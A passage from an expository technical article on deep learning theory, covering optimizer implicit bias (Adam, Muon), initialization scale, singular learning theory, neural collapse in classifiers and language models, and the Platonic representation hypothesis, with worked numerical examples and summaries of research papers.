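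Batch size can also affect which solution is learned. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, reaches gradient descent's margin instead of sign descent's. Batch size does not change the margin reached by Signum, which is sign descent with momentum. But *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) shows that without momentum, steepest descent on small batches may not classify the training data correctly.

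Muon, a newer optimizer for large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. An idealised version makes each update equally strong in all directions, so a gradient with 2 and 1 on its diagonal becomes an update with 1 and 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) showed that in linear classification, this idealised version maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input.

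In practice, Muon only approximates this operation, using five iterations of a polynomial, and adds a constant of 10⁻⁷ when it normalises the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with these two changes, Muon converges to the same linear separator as gradient descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient.

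Removing the constant isn't enough to restore the ideal behaviour. One round of a simpler formula turns the gradient above into an update whose entries have a ratio of 1.57, compared with 2 for gradient descent and 1 for the ideal update. Wu and colleagues recover the ideal margin by slowly increasing the number of rounds during training. Like the result for Adam, their theorem is about a limit that real training may never approach.

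### The scale of the starting weights

Starting weights can change the learned function even when the optimizer, the data and the function at the start are all the same. Take a network with the output

(a₁² − b₁²)x₁ + (a₂² − b₂²)x₂

and start all four weights at the same value, α. The network's output is then zero for every input, whatever α is. Now train it by gradient flow, with a squared-error loss, to give 10 for the input (3, 1). The effective weights in the table are the final values of a₁² − b₁² and a₂² − b₂².

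| Starting value α | Effective weights | Prediction for (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (3.00, 1.00) | −1.00 |
| 1 | (3.06, 0.83) | −1.40 |
| 0.1 | (3.31, 0.07) | −3.18 |
| 0.01 | (3.33, 0.003) | −3.33 |

With α = 10, each weight needs to change by less than 1% to fit the example. Over such a small range the network behaves like a linear model, and it reaches the solution that gradient descent would find for that model starting from zero. With a small α, the weights have to grow many times over, and each grows at a rate proportional to its size times its input. By the time a₂ has doubled, a₁ has grown eightfold, so the network fits the example almost entirely with the first input. The products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ stay at α² throughout, so a conserved quantity again affects what the network learns.

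Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed this transition in a two-layer model and demonstrated it in nonlinear networks. They called the behaviour at large scales the kernel regime and the behaviour at small scales the rich regime. In the 2020 version, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues analysed simple linear networks of any depth and found that width matters too.

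The scale of the starting weights, α, passes the test of counterfactual dependence because changing it changes the prediction. An explanation based on α doesn't require the exact starting weights of every unit. In the kernel regime, it is nearly enough to know that the starting weights were large. At intermediate scales, we need to know the value of α.

### A Bayesian answer

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes which weights a Bayesian learner would favour, without modelling the optimizer. This learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, the prior, and updates it on n examples to get the posterior. A region of weights has a higher posterior probability when its weights fit the examples better and when it contains more such weights.

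The learning coefficient, λ, measures the second factor. Around a minimum, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum loss fill a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², these weights form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10.

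*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that λ stays the same when we re-describe the weights in any smooth, reversible way. Sharpness can change when we do this. In the two-weight network, the minima (1.60, 1.25) and (3.07, 0.65) have different sharpness, but λ is ½ at both, so Dinh's objection to sharpness doesn't apply to λ.

With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), and each fits the data with a probability of about e^(−nL), where L is the loss per example. Multiplying these and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

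F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. When losses are equal, this is the region with the lowest λ, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. When losses differ, the answer depends on n. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.08 and λ = 50.

| Examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
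|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 425 |
| 22,550 | 2,305 | 2,305 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 8,576 |

The posterior gives more weight to the simple solution until about 22,550 examples, then switches abruptly to the complex one. With 1% more examples, the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of the complex solution. The formula leaves out smaller terms, but an error of 10 in the free-energy difference would move the switch by only about 550 examples.

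Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does this by taking random steps around the trained weights, with a penalty for straying too far, and recording the loss. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

where β controls how strongly the random steps favour low loss. If nβ is 1,000 and the average loss nearby is 3.05, compared with 3.00 at the trained weights, λ̂ is 50. The result can depend on β and on the strength of the penalty. The definition also assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum. If training stopped before reaching one, the random steps might find a lower loss, and λ̂ would then be negative.

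A more basic objection is that stochastic gradient descent doesn't sample from the posterior. Sampling from a posterior requires noise that persists, but the noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of batch and shrinks as the network fits every example. The posterior also depends only on the model, the prior and the data, so it can't explain why two optimizers learn different functions from the same examples.

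A Bayesian learner that starts with all directions equally likely, and rules out those that misclassify our training pair, gives the point (−1, 2) a 45% chance of being +. Gradient descent started from zero always labels it −, and sign descent always labels it +.

Singular learning theory may still describe training approximately, since a large region of good weights should be easier for a noisy optimizer to find, but researchers have to test this for each optimizer. The switch in the example also happens as the dataset grows, so explaining a sudden change during one training run on a fixed dataset requires a further argument.

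### When was training bound to find it?

Every set of weights that fits our pair gives (6, 2) the label +, because (6, 2) is twice (3, 1). To explain why a model trained on the pair gives this label, it is enough to say that training reached a perfect fit.

Weights that fit the pair perfectly can give (−1, 2) either label, so the fit alone doesn't explain which label it gets. If gradient descent started from zero, the data and the optimizer are enough to explain the label, because the weights point along (3, 1) from the first update. If it started from (0, 1) and stopped after a million updates, the explanation must also include the starting point and the number of updates. With 10 billion updates, it wouldn't need the details of either, as long as the starting weights were no larger than these.

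Even after long training, explaining which solution a network learned can require knowing how training went. In the deep linear networks that Gronich and Vardi studied, the gradients early in training determine which solution Adam approaches at a constant learning rate. Adam is still bound to maximise a margin, but which margin it maximises depends on the course of training.

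## Do trained classifiers settle into one predictable geometry?

The maximum-margin theorems for deep networks usually allow several solutions. Yet image classifiers trained for long enough tend to arrange their last-layer features in nearly the same way, a pattern called neural collapse. It is the closest counterpart in deep learning to Fisher's even sex ratio, because networks with different designs and training data seem to reach the same state.

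### The four properties

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score by multiplying the features (the activations that reach this layer) by that class's weights. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described four changes that happen when training continues after the network already labels its training examples correctly:

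1. Variability collapse (NC1): the features of all the training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
2. Simplex frame (NC2): measured from the average of all the features, the class means become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible.
3. Self-duality (NC3): each class's weights line up with its class mean.
4. Nearest class mean (NC4): the network gives each input the label of the class mean closest to its features.

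For two classes, the simplex frame is a pair of opposite vectors. For three, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and for four, to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(K−1).

With four classes, we can write the class means as (3, −1, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1, −1) and so on. Each has a squared length of 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the dot product of any two is −3 − 3 + 1 + 1 = −4. The cosine is therefore −4/12 = −1/3, an angle of about 109.5°. No four vectors can all be separated by a larger angle. If K unit vectors all have the same cosine c with one another, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This can't be negative, so c must be at least −1/(K−1). With 1,000 classes, the angle is only about 90.06°.

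Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with the same number of training images in every class. They trained each network for 300 or 350 passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network that did best on test images. As training went on, the features gathered around their class means, the means became closer to equal in length and more evenly spaced in angle, and the weights lined up with the means.

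They also proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the last layer is the maximum-margin classifier for its features. So the main thing to explain is why the features take this shape.

### Why the symmetric arrangement is best

The standard explanation relies on a drastically simplified model of the network. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed ignoring every layer except the last and treating the features of each training example as numbers that training can set freely. This unconstrained features model includes only features, last-layer weights and labels, leaving out the images and the architecture. It usually adds a penalty on the size of the weights and features.

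Comparing the tetrahedron with a flat square shows why the penalised model prefers the simplex frame. Suppose that each of four classes has weights and features pointing the same way, and that the product of their lengths is 3. A class's score is then 3 times the cosine of the angle between its weights and the features. On the square, the correct class beats its two neighbours by 3 and the opposite class by 6. On the tetrahedron, it beats all three rivals by 4. The average lead is the same, but the loss is

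ln(1 + 2e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.097 for the square

ln(1 + 3e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.053 for the tetrahedron

Reducing the correct class's lead over a close class by one point raises the loss more than increasing its lead over a distant class by one point lowers it. For weights and features of a given length, the loss is therefore lowest when the correct class leads all the others equally. Variability collapse has a similar cause. Replacing the features of a class with their average never raises the loss, and it reduces the penalty.

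*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proved that with cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability) and weight decay, simplex frames are the only global minima of this model. At every other point where the slope is zero, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so there are no worse local minima where training could get stuck.

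### From the best state to the state that training reaches

An equilibrium explanation of collapse must show both that collapse has the lowest loss and that training takes the network there. The second is harder to show without weight decay, because the loss then has no minimum for the network to reach and the maximum-margin theorems allow end states other than collapse.

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, followed the whole path of gradient flow in the unconstrained features model without weight decay and proved, under three assumptions, that it converges to collapse. The classes must be equal in size, their number must be a power of two, and training must start from a special arrangement, built from a matrix of 1s and −1s, in which it changes only the strength of a fixed set of directions. The proof uses a quantity that always falls, because the more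 obvious measures of distance from collapse can rise at first when there are eight or more classes.

With four classes, there are three such directions. Equal strengths give the tetrahedron, while two equal strengths and one of zero give the flat square. A strength of exactly zero stays at zero, so a network that starts on the square remains there. If the third strength starts tiny but positive, the square eventually becomes a tetrahedron, though this can take an extremely long time. In Garrod and colleagues' equations, once the scores are large, the third strength doubles relative to the others only when the scores double, by which point the total training time has roughly been squared. They argue that ordinary small random starting weights steer training away from such delays. Each direction also has a conserved quantity of the same form as a² − b² in the two-weight network.

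These results still assume that each image's features can change independently. In a real network, changing the weights of an early layer moves the features of many images at once, so training can take a different path than it does in the model.

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analysed a three-layer network that learns its features from data. They proved that variability collapse (NC1) approximately holds wherever the loss and its slope are both small. Where the slope is small, weight decay has removed any part of the features that doesn't affect the output. If the loss is also small, the output is close to the label, so examples with the same label must have nearly the same features. They then proved that gradient flow reaches such a point. The theorem assumes squared-error loss, an infinitely wide first layer, a smooth and bounded activation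 function (which excludes ReLU) and a penalty that keeps the weights spread out. It doesn't cover the simplex frame.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the global minima of very deep ResNets and transformers are close to collapsed, and get closer as depth grows. A rough calculation shows why depth helps. Suppose the network moves its features a total distance D in L equal steps, one for each block of layers. In a block with one weight matrix, a step of D/L needs weights of about that size, so the squared weights of all the blocks add up to about L(D/L)² = D²/L. With enough blocks, the penalty for moving the features any distance is close to zero, which leaves only the last layer's penalty. In a block with two weight matrices, each can have size √(D/L), so the total is about 2D at any depth.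 For networks with two-matrix blocks, Súkeník and colleagues have to assume that the weight-decay penalty shrinks towards zero as depth increases.

| Result | Setting | Main assumptions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* | Free features | Weight decay | Collapse is optimal, and no other arrangement traps training |
| Garrod and colleagues | Free features | Gradient flow, no weight decay, equal classes, special starting weights | Training reaches collapse |
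| Wu and Mondelli | Three layers | Gradient flow, squared error, infinite width, weight decay | Training reaches NC1 |
| Súkeník and colleagues | Deep ResNets and transformers | Weight decay, equal classes, depth tending to infinity | Collapse is optimal |

Nobody in this table proves that ordinary training takes a deep network to full collapse. For that step, the explanation relies on experiments.

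### Different targets, different geometry

The simplex frame depends on what the network has to predict. Súkeník and colleagues show that with squared-error loss and no constant term in the last layer, the best class features are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two classes is then 0, whereas in a simplex frame with four classes it is −1/3.

Regression networks predict numbers, so they have no classes to form clusters. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) measured a counterpart of each of the four properties in fully connected and convolutional networks. In the layers nearest the output, the features occupied about as many dimensions as the target had. That is one dimension for a network that estimates age from photographs, and two for a network that predicts a car's speed and steering angle. The features also took on the correlations among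 the targets.

The simplex frame fits this pattern. With four equally common classes coded as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, subtracting the average label from each gives the same tetrahedron as before. So if the targets had a different geometry, the features would too. Rangamani and Unal also report that their networks needed weight decay to collapse.

### When some classes are rare

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the classes have equal numbers of examples. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) used a close relative of the unconstrained features model to study imbalanced classes. They predicted that if the imbalance is severe enough, the weights of the rare classes become identical, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart. They called this minority collapse and confirmed it in experiments. According to a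 University of Pennsylvania summary of the work, minority collapse could be seriously unfair to minority groups when classifiers make high-stakes decisions.

We can work out the threshold in a simple version of the model. Let the penalty be λ/2 times the squared size of the weights plus the average squared length of the features. Suppose two rare classes each make up a share q of the data and currently have identical weights and features. Moving them apart slightly along an unused direction reduces the loss in proportion to q, but increases the penalty in proportion to λ√q, because a rare class's features add little to the average while its weights are penalised as much as any other class's. Separating them lowers the total of loss and penalty only if q is greater than λ².

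With λ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.25% of the data, or 25 images out of 10,000. Two classes with 20 images each would merge, but with 30 each they would stay separate. A real network penalises the weights of earlier layers instead of the features, so its threshold will differ. An engineer can still test the prediction by adding images or reducing the weight decay and checking whether the network starts to distinguish the rare classes.

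### Weight decay and the optimizer

In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far collapse depends on the training method. They did about 3,900 training runs, mostly with small ResNet and VGG networks on three image datasets, varying the optimizer, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Networks trained without weight decay showed little sign of collapse within ordinary training times. This is consistent with Garrod and colleagues' theorem, which concerns training that continues forever.

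Zhao and colleagues also found that collapse depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay. Collapse often occurred with Adam but not with AdamW. Adam adds the decay term to the slope and then rescales the total (coupled decay), while AdamW rescales only the slope and shrinks the weights in a separate step (decoupled decay).

NC0, a fifth measure added to study the difference, is based on the sum of the last-layer weights over all classes. In a simplex frame, this sum is zero for every feature. Gradient flow conserves the sum, and ordinary gradient descent changes it only through weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum halves about every 13,900 updates. Momentum of 0.9 cuts this to about 1,400 updates if the decay is coupled, but not if it is decoupled.

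These are the final measures from one set of runs on pictures of clothing. Lower values mean stronger collapse, and SGDW is stochastic gradient descent with decoupled weight decay.

| Optimizer | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

In these runs, AdamW did about as well as SGDW on every measure except NC0. The settings also matter a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues picked the run with the lowest NC3 for each optimizer, SGDW had an NC3 of 0.10 and AdamW 0.49, but AdamW had the lowest NC2 of all, at 0.14. They call this partial neural collapse. No measure reaches exactly zero, and researchers haven't agreed how low one must be to count as collapse.

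Zhao and colleagues' theorem about AdamW covers a simplified version that uses only the signs of the slopes, with the features already fixed in a simplex frame. Under these conditions, NC0 rises to (K−2)²/λ², where λ is now the weight-decay setting, and never returns to zero. With four classes, the resulting weights are proportional to (1, −1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1, −1) and so on. Subtracting their average, (−½, −½, −½, −½), from each leaves (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and its counterparts, which form a regular tetrahedron. That average shifts every class's score equally, so removing it doesn't change the network's predictions.

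In this theorem, collapse fails only in a direction that doesn't affect behaviour. With ten classes, that direction accounts for 64% of the squared norm of the weights, which is enough to make NC3 look poor. Some of AdamW's high NC3 in real networks may have the same cause. Remeasuring NC3 with the shared part of the weights removed would show how much.

### Depth can favour a flatter arrangement

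Wu and Mondelli report a 2024 theorem by Súkeník and colleagues about a version of the model with several layers, and no skip connections, after the free features. With more than two classes, the best solutions of this version have NC1 but not NC2 or NC3, because weight decay on a stack of layers favours features that use few dimensions.

The square and the tetrahedron also illustrate this. To reach a loss of 0.053, the tetrahedron needs three directions of strength 4, and the square needs two of strength about 7.2. If a network builds its scores by multiplying m matrices (counting the free features as one), the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of strength^(2/m) over the directions.

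| Matrices | Tetrahedron | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 7.56 | 7.47 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 5.37 |

Adding layers can make the simplex frame either more or less favourable. In the basic model, which has two matrices, the tetrahedron has a lower loss than the square. With three matrices the square's loss is slightly lower, and with four it is clearly lower. In the very deep networks that Súkeník and colleagues studied in 2025, skip connections let each block make a small change while adding almost nothing to the loss, so the advantage of using few dimensions disappears.

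### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, since it chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. In *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), Robert Wu and Vardan Papyan extended the definitions of neural collapse to such models. But language violates most of the theorems' assumptions. Súkeník and colleagues assume equally sized classes and one label for each context, whereas some tokens are far more common than others and the same text can have several continuations. A simplex frame for K classes also needs K − 1 dimensions, which for a vocabulary is usually many more than the model has.

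Variability collapse would also make a language model worse. "Paris" is almost certain to follow "The capital of France is", but it is only one of many possible words after "Next summer we are going to". If the model's features were identical wherever the next word was "Paris", it would have to give "Paris" the same probability in both places.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, a preprint, measured how far real models are from collapse. The study covered 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It grouped a model's features by the token that actually came next, then sorted the tokens into ten broad categories, and divided the total variance of the features into three parts:

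- Between 79% and 91% was variation among contexts with the same next token.
- Between 4% and 13% was variation among tokens in the same category.
- Between 4% and 12% was variation among categories.

One model, GPT-2 XL, had abnormal features and fell outside these ranges, with 69% of its variance within tokens and 28% between categories. Larger models weren't consistently closer to collapse. Abrahao concludes that the variation within tokens is stored information about the context, not a sign of incomplete collapse that more training would finish.

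Abrahao also shows that a common piece of evidence for a simplex frame, an average cosine of −1/(K−1) between class means, does not distinguish it from other arrangements. Researchers usually subtract the overall average before they compare class means. The centred means then add up to zero, and if they are equally long, their average cosine must be −1/(K−1). On the flat square, four pairs of classes have a cosine of 0 and two have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for the tetrahedron. Researchers therefore have to check whether the individual cosines are equal. Their standard deviation is 0 for the tetrahedron and about 0.47 for the square. Abrahao withdraws some of his own earlier claims for this reason, but Papyan and colleagues did measure the spread of the cosines, so their results for image classifiers still hold.

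The word "forbidden" in the title refers to a lower bound on the spread of features within a category. Suppose a category contains only "he" and "she". If the context helps predict which comes next, the features within the category must vary by at least an amount proportional to how informative the context is. Abrahao proves this for categories with two tokens and conjectures it for larger ones. In tests on real models, the bound's measure of information correlated with how far apart the tokens in a category were (a partial correlation of about 0.76), but not with the total variance of the features. The bound concerns total spread within a category, so this correlation supports Abrahao's interpretation more than it tests the theorem.

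### What does collapse explain about behaviour?

Papyan and colleagues thought collapse made classifiers more accurate. From when the networks first fitted their training images to the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet it fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran objected that collapse on the training data is a poor guide to performance on new data. The unconstrained features model illustrates this. It contains no images, so shuffling the labels at random doesn't change its best arrangement. A network large enough to memorise the shuffled labels could collapse perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new images. A few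 wrong labels shouldn't prevent collapse either, unless two identical images have different labels, because the network gives identical images the same features.

Zhao and colleagues tested the link to accuracy more directly. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they kept the total weight decay constant and gradually changed it from AdamW's decoupled form to Adam's coupled form. NC0, NC2 and NC3 steadily improved, but accuracy on held-out images barely changed, so at least in that experiment it didn't depend on these properties. Wu and Mondelli prove that variability collapse and a very low test error can occur together when the classes are well separated, but the separation of the data could be responsible for both.

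The nearest-class-mean rule specifies the label for every input, so it seems to be a more direct prediction about behaviour. But Zhao and colleagues found that networks followed this rule whenever their training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the other properties of collapse held.

The evidence about adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, has a similar weakness. Papyan and colleagues measured the smallest change that would alter a test image's predicted label and found that it grew as collapse progressed. The average increase was about ten times the median, so a few networks account for much of the average. In theory, the simplex frame should make a classifier harder to fool. If the class means have length 1, the boundary between two classes is 0.82 from each mean on the tetrahedron, but 0.71 for neighbours on the square. But these are distances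 in feature space, and the theory doesn't predict how far a small change to an image will move its features.

Defenders of collapse say it helps with other uses of a network. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Tomer Galanti and colleagues, which found that collapse improves transfer learning (reusing a network's features for a new task), and work by Litian Liu and Yao Qin, which connects collapse to detecting inputs unlike the training data. Both are plausible, because if classes form tight clusters, a few examples should be enough to locate a new class, and an unfamiliar image may land far from every cluster. But collapse should also limit transfer. If a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs has fully collapsed, all its training images of dogs have the same last-layer features, so those features can't distinguish one breed from another.

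## Do different networks end up with the same internal representations?

Neural collapse concerns only the last layer of a classifier. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued much more broadly that networks with different architectures, goals and training data increasingly represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover a statistical model of the reality that produces them.

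If different networks end up with the same internal representations, that would support a structural explanation. Differences between the networks couldn't explain the representations they share, so the explanation would have to be something they have in common, such as the world that produced their data. Fisher's argument about sex ratios is similar, since species with very different histories have the same ratio.

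It is easy to confuse three claims about a pair of networks:

- They give the same outputs on familiar data, meaning data like their training examples.
- They have the same internal representation.
- They behave in the same way on unfamiliar data.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers can't simply compare two networks unit by unit, because the networks may have different numbers of units. Instead they compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs. Huh and colleagues mainly use a measure called mutual nearest neighbours:

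1. Give both networks the same n inputs and record the activations in one layer of each.
2. For each input, list the k other inputs with the closest activations in the first network, and make the same list for the second.
3. Count the inputs that appear in both lists and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all n inputs.

A score of 1 means that the lists always match. Unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average.

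For example, suppose a layer with two units gives three inputs the activations A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 2). A second network is identical, except that the second unit's activations are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved. The two networks give the same output for every input. But in the second network C is at (0, 4), so A's nearest neighbour is B instead of C. A is still the nearest neighbour of both B and C. With k = 1, the score is therefore 2/3, compared with 1/2 for unrelated networks.

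This measure ignores the order of the k neighbours, their exact distances, and how the network arranges inputs that are far apart. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the distances. It calculates how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then how well the two sets of similarities match. It gives 0.88 for the stretched copy. A third method, model stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable linear layer and tests whether the combination works. That layer can undo the stretching, so stitching treats the two networks as equivalent.

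Whether the two networks have "the same representation" therefore depends on which differences matter for a given purpose. Stretching a unit doesn't change what information the layer contains, but it can change the results when someone uses the layer to search for similar photographs.

### Pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 other image tasks had representations more similar to one another. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks of the same design, trained on a wide variety of real and artificial images. If many of the weaker models came from this group, their representations may have differed because of their training data.

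Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the score only reached 0.16, an average of 1.6 matching neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten for unrelated networks. They leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences left to explain.

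The similarity scores rose when the language models received more detailed captions of the same images. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is useful evidence that the similarity depended on how much information the captions and images shared.

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for convergence. Imagine a world of discrete events and a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together. For a common type of loss, the best representation makes the dot product of the activations for observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

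ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If a and b each make up 10% of observations and occur together in 2% of pairs, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every event has a unique picture and a unique word, these probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so networks trained on either should learn the same dot products.

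This is an equilibrium explanation, and it passes the test of counterfactual dependence because different co-occurrences would lead to a different representation. But its main assumption is unrealistic. The word "dog" covers many animals that look different, and Huh and colleagues admit that a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech.

Some critics accept the similarity but not the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but the mathematical argument only needs the dot products to match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more serious objection that measures based on correlation can't establish what a representation is about. For example, if most photographs of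 cows also show grass, two networks might group the photographs in the same way because both rely on the grass, not because both have learned what a cow is.

### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score for unrelated networks matters more with CKA than with mutual nearest neighbours. The CKA score for such networks grows with layer width, roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of inputs, while the mutual nearest neighbours score depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and inputs (n). With CKA, a wider model can therefore seem more similar to other models when it isn't.

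Greater depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so width and depth both make similarity seem to increase with size.

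Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions, so that each image has the wrong one, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they find a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. An original score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

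Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and after it they found no systematic rise in similarity with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on nearby inputs showed no alignment after the correction, so the networks matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

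Huh and colleagues had also found only a very weak trend with CKA, which is partly why they chose a nearest-neighbour measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise says that the link between performance and similarity holds only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. It also says that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

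It is less certain that the convergence is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA compares distances across the whole dataset, while mutual nearest neighbours compares relations within small neighbourhoods. Neither measure tests large-scale relations, so networks might share those too. The paper proposes measuring relations and distances separately at both scales.

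### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

One explanation Huh and colleagues give for convergence is the contravariance principle of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2024), which holds that harder goals have fewer solutions. Training a network on more tasks should therefore reduce the number of representations it could end up with.

This works well for the two-weight linear model that must output 10 for the input (3, 1). If it must also output −1 for the input (−1, 2), the only weights that meet both requirements are (3, 1).

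The principle is harder to apply to hidden representations. Even a small set of solutions can contain very different ones. More importantly, extra tasks can't rule out differences that don't affect the output. The stretched copy of a network passes every test that the original passes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) claims that minimal solutions to hard tasks align strongly, but if "minimal" means having the fewest units, the stretched copy still qualifies. Some other pressure has to make training prefer one of the two. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks are biased towards simple solutions, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

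### A proof for linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, identify noise in stochastic gradient descent as another pressure toward the same representations. They study deep linear networks with fixed, invertible layers before and after the trainable ones. Two such networks can differ in width and depth and receive the same inputs in different forms, such as different units. Almost all lowest-loss solutions give them different representations. But training with finite steps and random batches acts approximately as if the loss included a small penalty on the average squared slope.

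In the two-weight network with output abx, an input of 1 and a noisy target, the average squared slope at a minimum is proportional to a² + b². If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared slope is 2.46 at the weights (3.07, 0.65) and 1.03 at (1.60, 1.25). It is lowest, at 1.00, when a and b are equal. The penalty therefore pushes training toward some minima rather than others, even though they all compute the same function.

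In larger networks, this preference fixes the relative sizes of the hidden features. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to reproduce two inputs that vary equally, with equally noisy targets. A second network receives the same data, but its second input is measured in units that make the values four times as large. The slope penalty makes both networks represent the two inputs at equal sizes in the hidden layer. Weight decay would instead make the second network's hidden layer represent the second input at twice the size of the first, which is the stretched copy described earlier.

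Ziyin and Chuang prove that minimising the loss with this small penalty makes every layer of one network match every layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale. They also list six things that break the result:

- weight decay
- gradient flow, which preserves differences in the starting weights
- rescaling or mixing the target outputs
- stopping at a saddle point instead of a minimum
- data with relevant features that only one network receives
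- the edge of stability, if the matching solution is too sharp for training to reach

The third is surprising because changing the units of the inputs does no harm. In the example above, doubling the units of the second output doubles the size of the second hidden feature.

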